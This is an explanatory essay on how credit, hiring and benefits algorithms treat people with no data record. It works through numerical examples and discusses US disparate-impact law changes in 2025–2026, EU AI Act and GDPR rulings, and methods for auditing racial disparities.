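A loan and a fraud check show why the limit matters. Suppose 100 people have no record, of whom 80 would repay a loan and 90 have claimed their benefits correctly. Neither a lender nor a benefits office can score them, so the lender refuses them all and the benefits office investigates none of them. Then both obtain new data that are informative but far from perfect.

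| | Loan | Fraud check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new data | All 100 refused | Nobody investigated |
| After the new data | 65 approved, 60 of whom will repay | 20 investigated, 13 of whom did nothing wrong |
| Reliable or honest people who gain | 60 of 80 | None of 90 |
| Reliable or honest people who lose | None of 80 | 13 of 90 |

The 20 reliable people the lender wrongly turns down are still without a loan, as they were before. The five who default may end up worse off than without the loan. The benefits office's mistakes, by contrast, harm people who had been safe. Even a perfect fraud model would only leave the 90 honest people alone, which the office was already doing.

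The effect of collecting more data depends more on how a system treats people with no record than on whether it offers loans or looks for fraud. At the New York vaccination site that checked identities against Experian's files, people without a record couldn't get a vaccine, so fuller files would have helped honest people pass the check. If a lender instead accepts everyone it can't score, new data can only lead it to refuse some of them.

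An organisation can also change what it does with data after collecting it. People in public housing gave the government information about their households to get a home. An immigrant may agree to have her rent reported so that she can get a credit card, but the report also records where she lives. She would have to weigh the card against future uses of her data, and auditing the lender's model can't settle that choice for her.

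Tucker would exempt people who have deliberately avoided leaving data. The exemption answers the objection in principle, but an empty file looks the same whether someone couldn't get a credit card or didn't want one. An organisation would have to ask people why they have no record, and someone hiding from an abuser or the immigration authorities may not want to answer.

### Helping people without wider collection

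A lender could have staff review applicants it can't score. Blattner and Nelson's simulation suggested that looking at evidence beyond the score can prevent wrongful refusals. But if a review costs $100 and leads to a loan 40% of the time, the lender needs to make at least $250 on each of those loans to break even. That may be realistic for a mortgage but not for a small loan. Reviewers also bring their own prejudices, and applicants have to wait longer.

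Better forms are a cheaper way to collect missing data. Tucker suggests that when people ask about a credit decision, the credit agency should tell them which data were missing. A tenant who learned that her file had no housing history could then send proof of her rent. Asking people about their circumstances can also be informative. In Bangladesh, households' own ratings of how well off they were had a rank correlation of 0.40 with their spending, compared with 0.23 for the phone model. But no money depended on those ratings, and people would have a reason to exaggerate if it did. Each extra question also gives applicants another chance to give up, and more than a quarter of those who tried to register for Novissi failed to get through five questions.

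A universal benefit doesn't require a prediction, but each person gets less or the programme needs more money. Rural Novissi had about $4 million for 154,238 registered people, enough to pay everyone $26 or the poorest 29% about $89 each. Paying everyone $89 would have cost nearly $14 million. In their 2022 study, Aiken and colleagues valued an extra dollar eight times as highly for someone living on $1 a day as for someone living on $2. On that basis, every method they tested for choosing recipients could do more good than paying everyone, provided that the government set the number of recipients and the size of the payments well. Their calculation keeps the budget fixed and doesn't count the distress of people whom the model wrongly rejects. A universal payment by phone would still have missed people without phones.

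Lenders could instead let applicants decide whether to share their bank or rent records. This respects people who want privacy, but applicants may soon feel pressure to share. Suppose five applicants have default risks of 6%, 10%, 14%, 18% and 22%, and a lender that can't tell them apart approves them all because their average risk is 14% and its limit is 15%. The safest applicant shares her records to get a lower interest rate. The average for the other four is now 16%, so the lender refuses them unless they share too. The applicants at 10% and 14% now have to share their records to get a loan they could have had without sharing before. Anyone who still declines to share looks like a bad risk, even if her only reason is privacy.

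A lender could prevent this by asking for extra records only after it has decided to refuse someone, and using them only to reverse that decision. Sharing could then help applicants but never hurt them, and people who preferred not to share would be treated as before. The lender would give up some profit. At the German furniture shop, such a rule would have let customers with middling credit scores and poor website data keep buying on credit, and the shop would have borne the losses from their defaults.

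## What do law and audits require when data are missing?

Few lenders are likely to use extra records only in applicants' favour unless the law requires it. Neither US nor EU law gives people a general right to be scored, so someone a system can't assess has to rely on laws written for other problems, mainly discrimination and the misuse of personal data.

### Who has to show what

A worker who brings a disparate impact claim has to trace a significant statistical disparity to a specific policy (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The employer can then give a business reason for the policy, and the worker can answer with a less discriminatory alternative. US credit rules recognised a similar test until July 2026.

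Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has no credit score, and 10% of one ethnic group and 40% of another have none. An applicant from the second group would be challenging the score requirement itself, so she doesn't need to examine the scoring model. She also doesn't have to prove that the lender meant to exclude her. The lender would reply that it can't price a loan for someone whose risk it doesn't know, which is a plausible business reason.

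The case would then depend on the alternative she proposes. She might suggest that staff review the payslips of applicants without scores, and the lender might reply that this costs too much for small loans. Neither side could easily prove its claim, because a lender that has never lent to such applicants doesn't know how many would repay.

### Why poverty usually doesn't count

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in lending. The National Consumer Law Center's analysis for consumer lawyers, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, lists the grounds ECOA covers: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance, and the use of consumer credit rights. The Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, adds disability and family status but omits age and public assistance.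 Neither law lists poverty or a thin credit file as a protected ground.

A lender can't refuse an applicant because her income comes from public assistance, but it can refuse her because her file is thin if it applies the same rule to everyone. To challenge that refusal, she would have to show that the rule disproportionately affects people who receive public assistance or another protected group.

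This indirect route can miss most of the harm. Suppose 40% of poor people and 5% of better-off people have no score, whatever their race, and that 10% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants are poor. Then 8.5% of white applicants and 12% of Black applicants have no score. Poor people are eight times as likely as others to be unscored, but a court comparing racial groups would see a gap of 3.5 percentage points.

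Legislators could ban discrimination based on poverty directly, as France did in 2016 when it added vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation to its list of prohibited grounds of discrimination. Lenders would still need a legal defence for considering income, since it affects whether people can repay.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability, review their pending cases and look for grounds to challenge state laws. It argues that the threat of liability pushes businesses to balance their decisions by race. That worry is reasonable when a company adjusts its results to avoid a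 lawsuit, but it applies less well to missing data, because a lender can review every applicant who has no score, whatever their race.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, but agencies can rewrite their own regulations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did so on 22 April 2026. Its page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, confirms that it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July. Under the new interpretation, which NCLC quotes, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected group. A lender that requires a credit score for ordinary commercial reasons does not have that intention.

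The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Courts may still read the ECOA differently from the bureau, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. NCLC argues that the ECOA uses the same phrase, "on the basis of", that the Court has read as supporting disparate impact claims in employment.

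Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the second case, so its reading of the Act is also one side's argument.

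Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the rule will matter most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans. Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in 2015, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on them. The rule therefore leaves less federal protection for the cards and small loans with which people often start a credit history.

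A US lender that refuses an applicant must still tell her the specific reasons or how to get them. Regulation B's sample form lists "no credit file" and "limited credit experience" as possible reasons, so an applicant can learn that missing records counted against her. The lender doesn't have to say which additional records would have changed its decision.

### Jobs, hospitals and state law

Disparate impact has a firmer basis in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In June 2026 the Justice Department nevertheless issued an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the opinion would impose three limits. Courts would presume that employment practices are job-related, and an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful. Workers would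 have to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity. Any alternative they proposed would have to serve the employer equally well.

The second limit could be especially hard to meet when data are missing. If a résumé screen skips applicants without formal work histories, the employer could blame the informal labour market for the missing histories and say that its software only reads what applicants supply. The third limit would make it harder to propose interviews for those applicants, since interviews take more of the employer's time.

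The opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state claims, as The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Mobley v. Workday continues under a separate age discrimination law. But workers may have less help from the government. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on hiring practices. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Supreme Court is also due to consider the role of disparate impact evidence in a school admissions case, which could affect employment law.

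Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the commission, defends the old approach. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated tools can exclude qualified workers because their designers used data that don't adequately reflect all workers. Until Congress passes new laws, she sees existing civil rights law as one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable. That law tests whether a screen measures what the job requires. A presumption that every screen is job-related would largely remove that test.

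In health care, patients depend more on the government to enforce rules against disparate impact, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision stopped private individuals from suing under them. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a final rule that ends the health department's use of disparate impact under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department dropped its equivalent rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The algorithm that ranked patients by cost produced the kind of unintended disparity that these rules addressed.

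States can keep their own laws. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections against credit discrimination, and Maryland amended its fair housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and other areas. An unscored applicant's chance of challenging a refusal may therefore depend on where she lives.

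### Europe's rules for training data

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on developers whether or not anyone sues. It classes software for credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits as high-risk, though it exempts tools for detecting financial fraud from the credit category. The data used to train and test a high-risk system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must also check the data for gaps and likely biases.

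These requirements concern past cases, so a lender could meet them all and still be unable to score someone with an empty file. Under another article, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data must ensure that those data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act doesn't specify what the organisation should do when it has no data about a person.

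Checking for bias may require information that companies are usually forbidden to process. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must then limit access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Sex, age and income are not on the GDPR's restricted list, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

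Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. It also proposed letting developers of other AI systems use sensitive data to look for bias.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The GDPR already gives people some rights against automated decisions. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

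The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank couldn't explain it and the bureau, which could, denied making a decision. The GDPR allows such decisions only in certain cases, for example when necessary for a contract or when the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

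The court ruled on a case in which the bureau had produced a score. It didn't have to consider what happens when a bureau returns no score and the lender's software automatically refuses the applicant, though that refusal could itself count as an automated decision.

The second case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that she could not afford it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a company in this position must explain, in a form people can understand, how it used their personal data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

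The court added that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, the tenant whose only account is a year-old credit card could be told that with five years of credit history instead of one, her risk under the invented loan formula would have been 15% and she would have passed. She could then use another GDPR right, to have incomplete data about her completed. That right depends on a company's purpose for holding the data, so a credit bureau might still argue that her rent payments are irrelevant.

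### How an audit can miss exclusion

An audit that covers only scored applicants can miss exclusion even if it compares both approval and error rates. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 70 in each group would repay. The lender can't score 10 people in group A and 40 in group B, and it refuses them all. It approves half of the scored applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
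|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Without a score | 10 | 40 |
| Approved | 45 | 30 |
| Approval rate among the scored | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate among all applicants | 45% | 30% |
| Reliable people refused, among the scored | 27 of 63 (43%) | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Reliable people refused, among all applicants | 34 of 70 (49%) | 46 of 70 (66%) |

Among all applicants, group B's approval rate is two-thirds of group A's. The US hiring guidelines, which the employment commission plans to withdraw, treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Selective labels make the last row hard to obtain in practice.

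Official audits can also overlook people whose data are missing. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This calculation leaves out anyone without a score.

### Tucker's proposal to name exclusion in law

Tucker wants legislators to treat exclusion as a harm in its own right. The Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023, would have required federal agencies' civil rights offices to report on "bias, discrimination, and other harms" from algorithms. Tucker would add "exclusion" to that list. Tucker also proposes "representation audits" to identify people who may lack the data an algorithm needs, and wants the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires to include checks for missing predictions.

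The proposal includes no steps for an organisation to take once it finds exclusion. The lender in the table could report that it had no score for 40% of group B and go on refusing those applicants. Publishing the figure might still help, because an applicant who wanted to challenge the policy would have the statistics for the first step of a claim.

Tucker expects the cost to companies to be modest. They would have to document failures that already occur, not collect new data, and many already check for missing inputs to improve their models. Tucker adds that ignoring exclusion can also be expensive if people sue or take their business elsewhere. The first two points are convincing. The threat of lawsuits has weakened in the United States since Tucker published the proposal in December 2025, because of the change to the credit rules.

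Another objection is that companies would collect more data about everyone so that they have fewer missing predictions to report. Tucker exempts people who have chosen to leave no data, and points out that the rule doesn't require companies to collect any. But a company with many missing predictions could reduce the number by buying profiles from data brokers, and those profiles are so often inaccurate that the company could end up replacing missing predictions with wrong ones.

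Companies might also fill the gaps with poor guesses. Tucker replies that auditors can at least examine a bad prediction, whereas a company that makes no prediction can avoid checks on accuracy. If a model is wrong about 10% of 60 applicants with full files and 30% of 40 applicants with thin ones, its overall error rate is 18%. If the company stops scoring the 40 applicants with thin files, the rate falls to 10%, but those applicants are no better served.

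Conversely, a lender could eliminate missing predictions by giving every unscored applicant the same failing score, but it would still refuse all of those applicants. An auditor therefore needs to know how many people got no prediction, how accurate the predictions were for people with thin files, and what happened to both groups.

### When nobody recorded who belongs to which group

Tucker argues that missing data are easier to audit than discrimination in results, because software can count missing inputs automatically and companies often lack the group labels needed to compare outcomes. This holds for the total number of missing inputs, but an auditor needs the same labels to find out, for example, that the system failed to score 40% of group B and only 10% of group A.

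US mortgage lenders must ask applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex, but Regulation B generally forbids asking about race for other kinds of credit. The government is also reducing what it collects. In May 2026 the CFPB removed the reasons for refusals, and the more detailed categories of race and ethnicity, from the data lenders must report on small businesses. Those reasons could have shown how many owners lenders turned down for lack of a credit history.

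In July the employment commission voted, subject to public comment, to scrap the EEO-1, its annual report on the make-up of companies' workforces (Morrissette, 2026, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*). Because the EEO-1 covers only employees, it could never show which applicants a hiring tool had rejected, but it could suggest which employers to investigate.

Asking people which group they belong to works only if enough of them answer. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. Of the 300 who say they belong to group A, the lender approves 180, or 60%. Of the 300 who say they belong to group B, it approves 135, or 45%. It also approves 185 of the 400 who don't answer. If all 185 belong to group B and the other 215 non-responders belong to group A, group B's approval rate is 31 points higher than group A's. If the 185 belong to group A and the 215 to group B, group B's rate is 49 points lower.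 Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor who ignores the 400 assumes that they resemble the people who answered.

Late answers cause a similar problem. If a lender surveys its customers a few months after approving them, it misses the people it refused, so the auditor would know the composition of the approved group and nothing about the rest. A company that updates its model every month may also have replaced the version under examination by the time the answers arrive.

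Auditors often estimate group membership instead. A common US method combines surname and address. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a particular neighbourhood. Someone with that surname who lives there then has three-to-one odds, or a 75% chance, of being Black. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

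If the auditor assigns each person to their most likely group, mistakes can make a gap between groups look smaller. In the example with 100 applicants per group, if the auditor misclassifies a random 20% of each group, the apparent approval rates become 42% and 33%, and the gap appears to be 9 points instead of 15.

Mistakes in guessing race that aren't random can exaggerate a disparity. A method based on addresses identifies Black people most easily in segregated neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are also poorer, the people it labels Black will have lower approval rates than Black applicants in general. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows how assigning everyone to their likeliest group can exaggerate or understate a disparity. It proposes counting each person partly in each group, in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. This removes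 one source of error, but the result can still be wrong if approval is related to race in ways that names and addresses don't capture.

A more cautious approach is to report the disparity as a range. The US tax authority doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from names and addresses. They calculated the disparity in two ways, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it, and checked the assumptions behind these calculations using North Carolina voters' self-reported race. They found that the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a large disparity even at the lower end, although its selection process did not use race.

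*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that aims to give a single, more accurate estimate. The method assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. In a test on North Carolina's voter file, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption is less likely to hold in hiring, where a recruiter may react to the name itself.

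All these methods need a correct name and a current address, so they work worst for people whose records are already hard to match. An auditor who drops these people may leave out many of the applicants the lender couldn't score.
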